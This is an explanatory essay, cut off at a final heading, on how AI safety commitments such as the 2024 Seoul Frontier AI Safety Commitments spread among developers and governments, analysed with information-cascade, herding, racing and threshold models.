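# How AI safety commitments spread from earlier to later adopters among governments and developers

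## What it means for a safety commitment to spread

Since 2023, governments and the companies that build advanced AI have made a growing number of public commitments on AI safety. These take the form of joint pledges, policies that companies write and publish for themselves, laws, and international declarations. Most of the parties can see who made commitments before them. Researchers who study how these commitments spread try to determine how far the earlier choices shaped the later ones. They draw on the economics of imitation and on political scientists' work on why countries adopt similar policies at similar times, and they use a dated record of who committed to what.

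On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to a single text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones.) The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, calling it a world first for so many leading companies to agree to the same commitments.

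The sixteen companies on that list may have made fewer than sixteen judgements that the text was sound. Perhaps four or five studied it closely and the rest signed because those four or five had, because two governments asked, or because their absence would have looked bad. A reader can't tell from the list which of these happened.

### Signing, publishing, enacting, carrying out

A commitment is a public undertaking on AI safety, and an adopter is a government or developer that makes one. A developer adopts a joint pledge by signing it and its own policy by publishing it. A developer's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when they appear is usually called a frontier safety policy. A government adopts a law by enacting it and an international declaration by signing it. In every case, carrying out the commitment is a separate step from adopting it.

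The Seoul text linked several of these acts. The signatories undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable and set out what the company would do on reaching it. So a signatory with no framework in May 2024 had adopted the pledge but did not yet have a policy to carry out.

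Some companies published a framework before they signed. The press release calls for frameworks only from companies that "have not done so already", and in it OpenAI's Anna Makanju mentions the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the year before. OpenAI signed at the same time as the other fifteen companies but published its framework earlier than those that wrote theirs after the summit. Anyone who ranks adopters as early or late therefore has to specify whether the ranking uses the date of signing or the date of publishing.

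Governments' commitments raise the same issue. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on the summit's second day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the result as an ambition to develop proposals in time for the French summit. A government could sign up to that without changing its laws. More recently, governments and companies have backed the same declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". It remains open to new endorsements, so later signatories will be able to see the first sixteen names when they decide. The US and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta.

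### Dating an adoption

The Seoul list has a single date and is in near-alphabetical order, so it doesn't show which company agreed first. The companies presumably did not all agree at the same time. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), a newsletter whose author attended the summit, described the agreements as largely settled before delegates reached South Korea, so the companies had agreed earlier and in private. The first company to agree had no other names to go by, while the last may have known of fifteen others, if the hosts chose to tell it.

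That gap in the record matters because adopters can only follow choices they can see. Sequential adoption means adoption one after another, where each later adopter can see at least some of the earlier choices. The single published date for the joint signing, 21 May, doesn't show whether the signatories agreed in such a sequence or whether sixteen legal departments worked through the same draft without knowing what the others were doing.

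Public dates also trail the events they record. Leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration, a separate text for governments, on 21 May, but the Australian government published *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) on 24 May. A researcher who collected dates from national websites would therefore date Australia's agreement three days late. The problem is larger for the company pledge. According to the update log on its official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added further organisations to the list on 7 February 2025. Those organisations could have agreed that week or months before, and if they agreed at different times, the log still gives them all the same date.

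It is safest to treat a public date as the latest date on which the adopter could have agreed. The earliest possible date is harder to find, because it would be the day a host first made contact or a board first discussed the matter, and few organisations announce either. The public date is still the right one for some purposes, such as studying companies outside the Seoul talks. They could respond only to what they could see, which was all sixteen adopting on 21 May, but that date is close to useless for companies inside the talks.

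By contrast, signatories that had no framework in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds they had not yet written. Their recorded date of adoption therefore came before the hardest judgement in the undertaking, which was how much risk is too much.

### Why adopters make the same choice

Six explanations compete whenever several adopters do the same thing:

- Independent assessment. Each adopter looks at the same facts for itself, and the facts lead them all to the same answer.
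- Deference. A later adopter gives earlier adopters' choices weight as evidence, in place of or above its own assessment, on the reasoning that they probably knew something.
- Payoff interdependence. One adopter's choice changes what the commitment costs or gains another; a promise to hold back a dangerous model is cheaper to make once competitors have made it.
- Reputation. The adopter cares how abstaining would look to customers, regulators or the public, whatever it thinks of the text.
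- Pressure. A convener, or a party with more power, wants the signature and is in a position to ask for it.
- Common shock. An event, deadline or request moves many adopters at once without any of them following another.

Seoul offers some evidence for nearly all of these. According to the press release, the two governments "secured" the commitment from the companies, a word that suggests they acted as conveners. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the organisers reused the invitation list from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and that selected companies presented their safety measures to the leaders' session. A company due to appear before heads of government has a reason to prepare something to present. The Guardian's newsletter credits the summit with giving companies a hard deadline and a stage, and so a motive to sign,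 which would also make it a common shock. As for reputation, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public would easily have concluded that a company that had not signed was doing too little.

The companies' own accounts are of limited help. The press release carries remarks from people at, or advising, thirteen of the sixteen companies, and none of them gives another company's signature as a reason for signing. G42, a technology company from the Emirates, was "proud to join this coalition", and the Technology Innovation Institute was delighted to join the other global players, but being pleased to join others does not amount to treating their participation as evidence. However, the companies supplied these remarks for a government announcement, and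 few firms would use one to say that they had relied on a competitor's judgment.

The explanations also overlap. A host government's deadline is both pressure and a common shock, and a company might defer to OpenAI's judgement on the risks while worrying about how its own absence would look. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the economic theory, says that most applications of the theory involve several such factors together. The realistic aim is to find out how much each contributed.

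Political scientists have a narrower term, "diffusion." *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005) uses it for processes of uncoordinated interdependence, in which adopters affect one another without anyone arranging it, and not for the resulting cluster of similar policies. By that definition, the joint signing at Seoul was hardly diffusion, because two governments coordinated it. A developer that read the list in June and then wrote its own policy would be a much better candidate.

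### Herding and information cascades

Herding is the broadest term for the observed pattern of many adopters making the same choice, whatever their reasons. An adopter's private signal is what it knows from its own assessment and others cannot see, such as the results of unpublished tests on its models. Social information is what it infers from the visible choices of others. An information cascade is one form of herding, in which the social information is strong enough that the adopter would make the same choice whatever its private signal was. This is the extreme form of deference. In milder deference, earlier choices tip a close decision, but a strong private signal would still override them. Milder deference is probably more common and is certainly harder to detect.

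Economists have not always distinguished herding from cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that "herding" has several meanings in their field, and that one of the two founding papers used it for what is now called a cascade. Either can occur without the other. If every developer could read every other developer's test results, they would all end up behaving alike because each would be acting on the same full evidence, which is a herd without a cascade. A cascade can occur without a herd when adoption by some makes adoption less attractive to the next. After a long run of adopters, a newcomer may refuse to join regardless of its own private signal, because so many others already have. A developer that saw an advantage in being the last one not bound by a pledge would fit this description.

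A cascade and a set of well-informed agreements produce the same list of adopters. They differ in what each adopter privately believed, which outsiders don't know. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, identifies the lack of data on private beliefs as the main obstacle to telling the causes of herding apart in financial markets. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, overcame this obstacle by having subjects report their beliefs as well as make choices, so they could tell which runs of identical choices were cascades. Nobody is in a position to ask sixteen AI companies what they privately believed and rely on the answers.

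### What a long list is worth

An objection from nineteenth-century anthropology applies to the sixteen names. When Edward Tylor compared customs across many peoples, Francis Galton asked him how many of those peoples had taken their customs from a common source. Customs taken from a common source were copies of one original, so counting them separately inflated the evidence.

Statistics gives the objection a size. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest textbook case there are $n$ equally precise estimates, and the errors of any two have the same correlation $\rho$. The equivalent number of independent estimates is then

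$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Sixteen estimates with a correlation of 0.2 are worth four independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth just under two. At 0.2, no number of additional names would bring the total above five. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. The right correlation for AI developers is unknown, and a signature is much cruder than an estimate, so these figures are only an illustration. They do show that a little copying or shared error can reduce sixteen sources to the equivalent of a few independent ones.

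Deference is one source of the correlation, but companies that read the same few research papers and hire from the same small pool of specialists can also make the same mistake without looking at what the others do. Even if sixteen companies assess the same facts independently, their assessments may count as fewer than sixteen separate judgements.

How long agreement lasts also depends on what caused it. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' account of the basic cascade model, late adopters follow a crowd whose choices reflect only slightly more information than any one member holds privately. A modest piece of public news can therefore be enough to change the next adopter's decision, and later ones too. Conformity is much more stable in models where deviants face sanctions. If signatories joined out of deference to earlier adopters, one embarrassing test result might undo the agreement, whereas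 agreement that rests on government pressure should last about as long as the pressure does. Agreement based on payoff interdependence can also unravel when a rival leaves, because keeping the commitment becomes less worthwhile for the remaining signatories, even though they have learned nothing new about the risks.

The same theory implies a remedy for the weakness of deference. If later adopters can see the evidence behind earlier choices as well as the choices themselves, their shared belief moves steadily closer to the truth as their numbers grow. A signature alone shows only the choice. Under the Seoul text, signatories' frameworks should also explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, although companies may withhold sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. A published policy that includes these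 details helps a later adopter more than another signature does.

Adopting a commitment is also separate from keeping it. A developer can test its models and hold back the dangerous ones without having signed anything, or sign and then do neither. The Guardian complained that the Seoul agreements lacked means of enforcement and had hardly enough detail to tell whether anyone was trying to follow them. BetaKit found it similarly unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris call. Weak enforcement also makes signatures less informative. If signing requires little and nobody can check what follows, a company that privately thought the text unsound might sign as readily as one that admired it. A later adopter that treats each signature as a considered endorsement would then be deferring to judgements that some of the signatories never made.

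## How an information cascade forms

A later developer can be careful and still defer to judgements that nobody made. Two papers from 1992, written independently, showed how people deciding one after another may settle on the wrong choice and stay there, even when each draws the right inference from what they can see.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates a cascade with a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. It is common knowledge that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing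 from her choice and reasons as she did. All hundred people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second diner had followed her own tip instead of joining the first diner, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him. Joining the first diner does her no harm, but it keeps her information from the other ninety-eight people. Banerjee calls their loss a "herd externality".

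### The model, one developer at a time

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculate how often a cascade leads to the wrong choice. Applied to safety commitments, their simplest model has developers decide in a fixed order whether to sign. At the outset, the commitment is equally likely to be worth making or not. Every developer would want to sign if it is worth making and refuse if it isn't.

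Before deciding, each developer makes its own assessment, which gives it a favourable or unfavourable private signal. Every signal has the same probability $p$ of being correct, which is above one half, and developers' errors are independent. Each developer sees all its predecessors' choices but not their signals. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin. The model leaves out rivals' costs, reputation and the option of waiting.

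A favourable signal multiplies the odds that the commitment is worth making by $p/(1-p)$, and an unfavourable one divides them by the same factor.

The first developer has only its own signal, so it signs the commitment if the signal is favourable and refuses if not. Anyone watching can therefore infer the signal from its choice.

If the first developer signed and the second developer's signal is also favourable, the second signs too. If the second's signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin. A second signature could therefore follow either two favourable signals or one favourable signal, one unfavourable signal and a coin toss that favoured signing.

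The third developer knows this. If the commitment is worth making, the chance of seeing two signatures is $p \cdot p + p(1-p)/2$, or $p(1+p)/2$. If it isn't, the chance is $(1-p)(2-p)/2$. Now give the third developer an unfavourable signal of its own. Its odds that the commitment is worth making become

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{(1-p)(2-p)}\times\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{1+p}{2-p}.$$

This is greater than 1 whenever $p$ is greater than one half, which the model assumes. So the third developer signs against its own staff's assessment, which is the right decision given what it knows. With $p = 0.7$, the odds are about 1.3 to 1, so it is 57% confident that the commitment is a good one.

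The fourth developer can work out that the third would have signed whatever its signal. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third signature, faces the same odds as the third, and also signs, as does every developer after it. Two refusals at the start lead to a run of refusals in the same way. If one of the first two developers signs and the other refuses, their signals must have been opposite, and the third decides as though it were the first. Under these rules, a cascade begins as soon as either signatures or refusals lead by two.

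### How often the crowd is right

Suppose the commitment is in fact worth making. After two developers have decided, the chance of a right cascade is $p(1+p)/2$, the chance of a wrong one is $(1-p)(2-p)/2$, and the chance that no cascade has begun is $p(1-p)$. Each undecided pair puts the process back at the start, so the same proportions apply again to whatever remains. With $p = 0.7$:

| Developers who have decided | Right cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
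|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Long run | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

A developer that ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time. Watching all its predecessors' choices raises a late developer's accuracy only to about 75%, even though there could be hundreds of independent assessments to learn from. If it could also see its predecessors' signals, its accuracy would approach 100%. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that observing choices alone always gives less than half of that potential gain, however good the signals are. At $p = 0.7$, it gives about 18% of the gain.

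Even when each private signal is barely better than a guess, a cascade is almost certain to start by the time ten developers have decided. The chance that none starts is below 0.1%.

The outcome depends heavily on the order in which signals arrive. Everyone signs if the first two signals are favourable and the next two unfavourable, but everyone refuses if the same four arrive in reverse order.

### Sixteen signatures in a row

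The model's number for the list of sixteen companies from Seoul is only illustrative. It assumes that a company's private view of a safety text has a reliability of 0.7, and nobody knows the real figure.

Suppose sixteen developers decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions, and all sixteen sign. Once the first two have signed, the other fourteen are certain to follow, so the probability that all sixteen sign equals the probability that the first two do. That probability is 59.5% if the commitment is worth making and 19.5% if it isn't. An observer who started at even odds that the commitment is worth making therefore ends up at about 3 to 1, or 75% sure. Sixteen independent favourable signals would have brought the same observer to about 770,000 to 1.

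The more worrying figure is the 19.5% chance that all sixteen developers in this sequence will sign a commitment when it isn't worth making. If each developer acted only on its own signal, the chance would be less than one in 200 million.

These results depend somewhat on the assumption that a developer with balanced evidence flips a coin. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which that developer follows its own signal. The first two signatures then reveal two favourable signals, and an observer who sees sixteen signatures is 84% sure. If developers with balanced evidence always copied instead, every developer after the first signatory would also sign, and the observer would be 70% sure. Under any of these rules, the sixteen signatures are worth between one and two independent assessments.

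Small differences in expertise also have a large effect. Suppose the first developer's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. If the second developer's signal conflicts with the first's, there is no longer a tie, because the first signal is more accurate. The second developer therefore copies the first, and so do all the rest. The group's long-run accuracy falls from 75% to 71% because its first member became slightly better at assessment. A public report of the same quality, released before anyone decides, has the same effect. If other developers believe that the best-known company tests its models a little more carefully than they do, its early signature may be the only one that carries any information. To guard against this, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts keep a similar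 order, according to the survey.

In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues listed the conditions they looked for before applying their model to a case: people act in sequence, combine their own information with their predecessors' choices, learn by watching rather than talking, and face no sanctions or interdependent payoffs that might push them to act alike. Two governments asked for the Seoul signatures, so the model fits the negotiations badly. It fits a developer outside the negotiations better, but that developer has to guess how the sixteen signatories decided. The list of signatories is close to the 770,000-to-1 case if they assessed the draft without knowing one another's answers and their errors were unrelated, but it may be close to the 3-to-1 case if each knew who had already agreed.

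### Why a small disclosure can end a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. In the example, the seventeenth developer with an unfavourable signal is only 57% confident when it signs. Suppose someone now publishes an unfavourable finding about the commitment, and such findings are right with probability $q$. The developer will then refuse if $q$ is above $(1+p)/3$, which is also about 57% at $p = 0.7$. A public report can therefore end the cascade even if it is much less reliable than any one company's own assessment.

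After the report, developers again act on what they privately know. Those with a favourable signal still sign, so the report doesn't reverse the cascade by itself. But later developers can now learn from each choice, and a few refusals could start a cascade of refusals. The report would have had the same effect however many developers had already signed, whether two or sixteen.

In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how much such disclosures help over time. With $p = 0.75$ and no public information, the right cascade is under way at the thousandth person 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. They give a possible real example from a New Mexico village, where growers took up a hybrid seed corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption among the 84 growers rose from zero in 1945 to 60%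 in 1947, then fell to 3% within two years because the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. This fast reversal is weak evidence of a cascade, since growers who had each judged the seed for themselves would also have dropped it after eating the corn.

Fragility also depends on developers recognising how little information the crowd has. People often count sources as independent when they aren't. A developer that took all sixteen signatures for independent assessments would accept the odds of 770,000 to 1, and it would need sixteen unfavourable findings, each as reliable as a private signal, to return to even odds. The survey describes a model by Eyster and Rabin in which everyone makes this mistake. In the model, early choices get far too much weight, and late arrivals become very confident in wrong conclusions. A long herd then becomes harder to break as it grows, which is the reverse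 of the 1992 result. So a commitment's survival after bad news doesn't show that its adopters assessed it independently, because they may have overcounted the earlier signatures.

### Private evidence strong enough to overrule the crowd

After two signatures at $p = 0.7$, a developer needs private evidence that beats odds of about 3 to 1 to justify refusing, which means its signal must be right more than 75% of the time. A refusal at that point is very informative because everyone can see that the developer knew about the signatures. Later developers will probably refuse too.

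*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) turns this into a general condition. Private signals are bounded if there is a limit to how convincing they can be, and unbounded if arbitrarily convincing ones occur, however rarely. An earlier draft (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) states that wrong herds can arise if and only if the strength of private signals is bounded. If it is unbounded, somebody eventually gets a signal strong enough to go against the record, however lopsided, so a wrong herd can't last.

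For safety commitments, the condition probably fails. A developer could get near-conclusive private evidence that one of its models is dangerous, for instance by watching it do something dangerous in a test. But it is hard to think of a test that would settle whether a particular text is a sound response to such dangers. The theorem also concerns the long run, and sixteen developers are too few to count as one. According to the survey, learning from unbounded signals can be so slow that an outsider couldn't tell it from no learning.

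The same condition matters for fixing cascades with better evaluations. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) compares sources of private information by how valuable they are once people also learn from one another's choices. It shows that, unless the other source is worthless, one source can be better in every decision problem only if its signals are unbounded. If every developer gets a better test whose signals are still bounded, the late developers will be no better off, or worse off, in some decisions. The proof uses a decision in which acting is worthwhile only when the evidence is almost conclusive. Deciding to release a very dangerous model might be one of those, though most decisions about pledges are surely less extreme.

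Smith and Sørensen also consider people with different preferences. Learning from others' choices can then stop in another way, which they call confounded learning. Different types of people keep making different choices, but no one can infer from the proportions which state of the world they are in. A company that gives its models away may well want different things from a commitment than a company that rents access to them. Each would then learn little from the other's refusal about whether the text is sound, and a mixed record of signatures and refusals could grow for years without becoming more informative.

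### A signature or a policy

Information cascades form partly because a signature is a yes-or-no choice that doesn't show how confident the signatory was. A developer that is 57% confident in a commitment looks the same on the list of signatories as one that is 99% confident.

A signature and a refusal need not be equally strong evidence of whether a commitment is sound. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) calculates their relative weight when signals are more reliable in one state of the world than in the other. As a made-up example, suppose companies form a favourable view of 90% of sound commitments but also of 40% of unsound ones, because pledges are pleasant to read. Before any cascade starts, a signature then multiplies the odds that the commitment is sound by 2.25 and a refusal divides them by 6, so one refusal more than cancels two signatures. If companies are in fact inclined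 to like safety pledges, anyone assessing a list of signatories should give more weight to a refusal than to a signature.

Finer choices can remove the cascade altogether. If a developer could commit to any degree, and a slightly better opinion always produced a slightly stronger commitment, the degree would reveal the opinion, and later developers could add it to their own. But according to the survey, Lee's *On the convergence of informational cascades* (1993) showed that wrong cascades always remain possible when the options are discrete, however many there are.

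Adding a few options can even make the outcome worse. The survey gives an example in which the right level of commitment is either 0 or 1 and the penalty is the square of the distance from it. With only those two options and $p = 0.7$, the first developer picks the one its signal favours, which reveals the signal. If a halfway option is added, a developer that is 70% sure full commitment is right faces an average penalty of 0.3 for committing fully and 0.25 for going halfway. It therefore goes halfway, as it would with the opposite signal. Because its choice reveals nothing about its signal, every later developer goes halfway too. Under the tie-breaking rule in this example, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the long run is about 0.39 with two options, 0.5 with three, and below 0.2 with five. When signals are very poor, at $p = 0.51$, even 49 options do not reduce the error below its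 level with three.

The Seoul pledge looks much like the halfway option. It left the thresholds to be set later, so companies could sign comfortably whether they had firm views on them or none. Frontier safety policies give developers a much finer range of choices, and each risk, threshold and response a developer includes can reveal something about what it believes.

But a long text doesn't necessarily offer a fine-grained choice, because developers that copy whole clauses are choosing among only a few options. Banerjee's full model shows that people can also herd when the options are continuous. The options in that model are points on a line, but only one exact point has a payoff, so it is better to choose a predecessor's exact point than one close to it. Developers would face the same payoffs if a regulator or a customer accepted only policies that matched a familiar template. They would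 then have good reason to adopt the template unchanged, even if their own view differed from it.

### Reasons, results and refusals

Published reasons work against cascades by revealing private signals, but they have to be fairly complete. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version in which each person sees everyone's earlier choices and also learns the private signal of the person immediately before them. The extra signal helps, but wrong cascades still form and can last forever, because the accumulated choices eventually outweigh both that signal and the person's own. In ordinary life, people explaining a decision usually give a reason or two of their own and leave out those they picked up from others, so the next person doesn't learn the earlier evidence.

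The Seoul text's exemption for sensitive commercial information could allow a similar gap. If a company publishes its threshold and general method but withholds its test results, a later developer can check whether the reasoning is coherent but not whether the results were right, and those results make up most of the private signal.

Later adopters can settle on a worse choice even when they see how earlier commitments turned out. Another of the survey's examples has two courses of action. The first yields either 1 or −1 and the second either 2 or −2, and once someone tries a course, everybody learns what it yields. If the first looks promising early on and does yield 1, everyone may stick with it and never discover that the second would have yielded 2. Similarly, AI developers might adopt a mild commitment and find it harmless and easy to keep, but they would learn nothing from its success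 about a stricter one that nobody had tried.

Refusals are often missing from the record. The Seoul list names the companies that signed but doesn't show whether others declined. In a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, which the survey also covers, people can see how many others have adopted but not who refused, and they don't know how late they are in the order. A cascade of refusals then can't start, and in a large population a cascade of adoption is certain, whether or not adopting is a good idea. This changes if people have some idea of their place in the order, because a latecomer who sees few adopters can infer that others considered adopting and declined. The "Paris call" is closer to this second case, since a developer considering it now can at least wonder why Google and Meta were not among the first to sign.

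### When investigating costs something

So far every developer has got its private signal for nothing. A price on it, however small, makes cascades start earlier.

Suppose the first developer pays for an assessment and acts on it. If the second paid for its own, the result could at most contradict the first, which would leave it indifferent between the two choices. Since no result would give it a positive reason to choose differently, it copies the first developer for free. The third and all later developers reason the same way. Sixteen signatures then reflect only one assessment, and an observer can be 70% sure that the choice is right, compared with 75% in the model where signals are free. According to the survey, in several richer models even a small unavoidable cost stops the group from ever learning the truth, despite the usual safeguards of unbounded signals or finely graded choices.

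A group can even do worse than its members would in isolation. If the second developer misreads the first one's choice one time in ten, perhaps because it relies on a news summary of the policy, it will be right 66% of the time by copying and 70% of the time by investigating. It may still prefer to copy if the extra four points don't justify the effort. Developers that depart from the majority are then better informed, on average, than those that copy it, because they have investigated.

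The assumption that investigating is expensive is perhaps the most important one for AI commitments. To judge a commitment properly, a developer has to test its own models for dangerous capabilities, check the text against its release plans and estimate what each threshold would cost. A large laboratory might do much of this anyway. A small company, or a government without technical staff, would have to pay extra for it, and can read someone else's conclusion for free. If cost drives deference, deference should be most common among adopters with the least capacity to investigate.

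Making earlier choices harder to see can improve later ones. Banerjee found that people who don't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from observing anyone. At $p = 0.7$, if five developers answered in sealed envelopes and a host then opened all five, the sixth would be right 84% of the time. Each of the first five would be right 70% of the time, so those who would otherwise have had someone to watch would lose a few percentage points of accuracy. The host of a summit could collect answers this way quite easily.

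Peres and colleagues asked how many people in a long sequence need to act on private information alone when nobody can tell which ones they are. The best policy is for the person in position $t$ to do so with a probability proportional to $1/t$, so the number of such people grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. For $p = 0.7$, their formula gives roughly $24/t$, which, taken literally, means the first 24 developers would all decide for themselves. Only sixteen companies signed at Seoul. The result is about very long sequences, so it only hints that everyone in a group of sixteen should decide independently.

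### Commitments that adopters can revise

Each decision in the 1992 model is final, but a developer can rewrite its own policy at any time, and a government can amend a law, though less easily.

Wrong cascades should be easier to correct when adopters can reverse their decisions. The survey describes a model by Caplin and Leahy in which firms keep receiving private information about a project and can pull out at any time. Wrong cascades eventually end in this model because every firm learns enough to act correctly. But for a long time, each firm stays despite its private doubts because it sees the others carrying on. Then a few leave, the rest learn that the doubts were widespread, and many quit at about the same time. A stable list of adopters of AI safety commitments could hide the same build-up of doubt.

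The right choice can also change. AI systems improve quickly, so a threshold that made sense for one generation of models may be too loose or too strict for the next. In the survey's example, there is a 10% chance that circumstances are redrawn once, and therefore a 5% chance that the right choice changes. That possibility is enough to make the next person use private information again, and the crowd switches a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right choice changes.

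Being able to revise a policy at any time helps only if adopters keep assessing it. A developer that signed because others had, and never made its own assessment, has no doubts of its own to act on, so it has no particular reason to revise its policy until another adopter does.

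## Other reasons to follow an earlier adopter

In the cascade model, an earlier signature matters only as evidence about the text. But a developer that has finished its own assessment and has nothing to learn from others' can still have good reason to sign only after a rival does.

### When a rival's commitment makes one's own cheaper

Suppose developers A and B are each considering a promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and both know exactly what the promise is worth. A developer that keeps it alone loses customers to the other. If both keep it, neither loses customers, and both avoid an accident that would hurt the whole industry. The payoffs here are invented, with A's first in each pair:

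| | B commits | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A stays out** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B are each deciding whether to make a safety commitment. If B commits, A gets 4 by committing and 3 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets 0 by committing and 2 by staying out. B faces the same payoffs, so each prefers to commit only if the other does. If they decide at the same time, A should commit only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. If they decide in turn and can't reverse their choices, A can safely commit first because it knows B will follow. An observer would see one signature and then another, as in a cascade, although B inferred nothing about the commitment's merits from A's signature.

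If the payoff for staying out while the other developer commits rises from 3 to 5, each developer does best by staying out whatever the other does, so A's signature gives B no reason to sign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes safety cooperation in roughly this way, with each actor benefiting when others invest in safety but preferring that they bear the cost. If that description is right, something other than rivals' signatures must explain any growth in the list of signatories.

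The strategic game that developers face may depend on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and holding back ("pacing") is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so the same two firms with the same information could do either.

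As a rough illustration of their formulas, suppose two level firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both develop at full speed, and safety research moves at half that speed. Pacing development to match safety research would halve that growth, so both firms do better by pacing once racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. But a firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by pausing alone, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. The firms can therefore keep racing well after both would gain from slowing down.

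Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A developer that follows a rival for this reason needs more than the rival's signature to know whether the rival is keeping its promise.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that raised only their own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and also when they had fallen behind. Both results need replication because they come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants'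 choices, done after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses.

A cascade can also be stronger when developers benefit from making the same choice as others (payoff interdependence). Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a tiny benefit from matching makes a developer with balanced evidence copy its predecessor instead of choosing at random. Every later adoption then depends on the first assessment.

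Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a model in which each adoption of an option makes it less attractive to the next person, and this effect grows without limit. People end up alternating between two options, even when they are almost certain which is better in itself, so they never settle on the same choice.

### A chain that one developer can break

Developers differ in how many others must adopt a commitment before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows.

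Suppose sixteen developers each need a different number of others to sign before they will, from 0 to 15. The developer that needs none signs first, then the one that needs one signature, and so on until all sixteen have signed. If the developer that needed one signature now needs two, and the other fifteen stay the same, only the first developer signs. If instead the only change is that the developer that needed seven signatures now needs eight, the list stops at seven.

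Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. He found similar jumps with less contrived thresholds. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation is modest. When it passes roughly 12.2, nearly all 100 do, although the average threshold is still 25. A slight change to a summit's invitation list could likewise lead to far more or far fewer signatures for the same text.

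An adopter's decision also depends on whom it watches. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and someone who will join only once half the crowd has joined stays out. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the 48, and each friend counts double, the perceived share is 52.5% and the person joins. A developer might likewise give extra weight to its closest competitors.

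A departure from a group can set off what Granovetter calls a "reverse bandwagon". Suppose all sixteen developers have signed, and each needs as many others to stay as it needed to join. If the developer with a threshold of 15 leaves, nobody follows. If the one with a threshold of 3 leaves, the twelve more reluctant developers leave one by one, and three remain. If the developer that needed nobody leaves, all the others eventually leave too. A single exit that nobody follows is therefore poor evidence against payoff interdependence, because the member that left may have been the most reluctant one.

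### Being wrong in company

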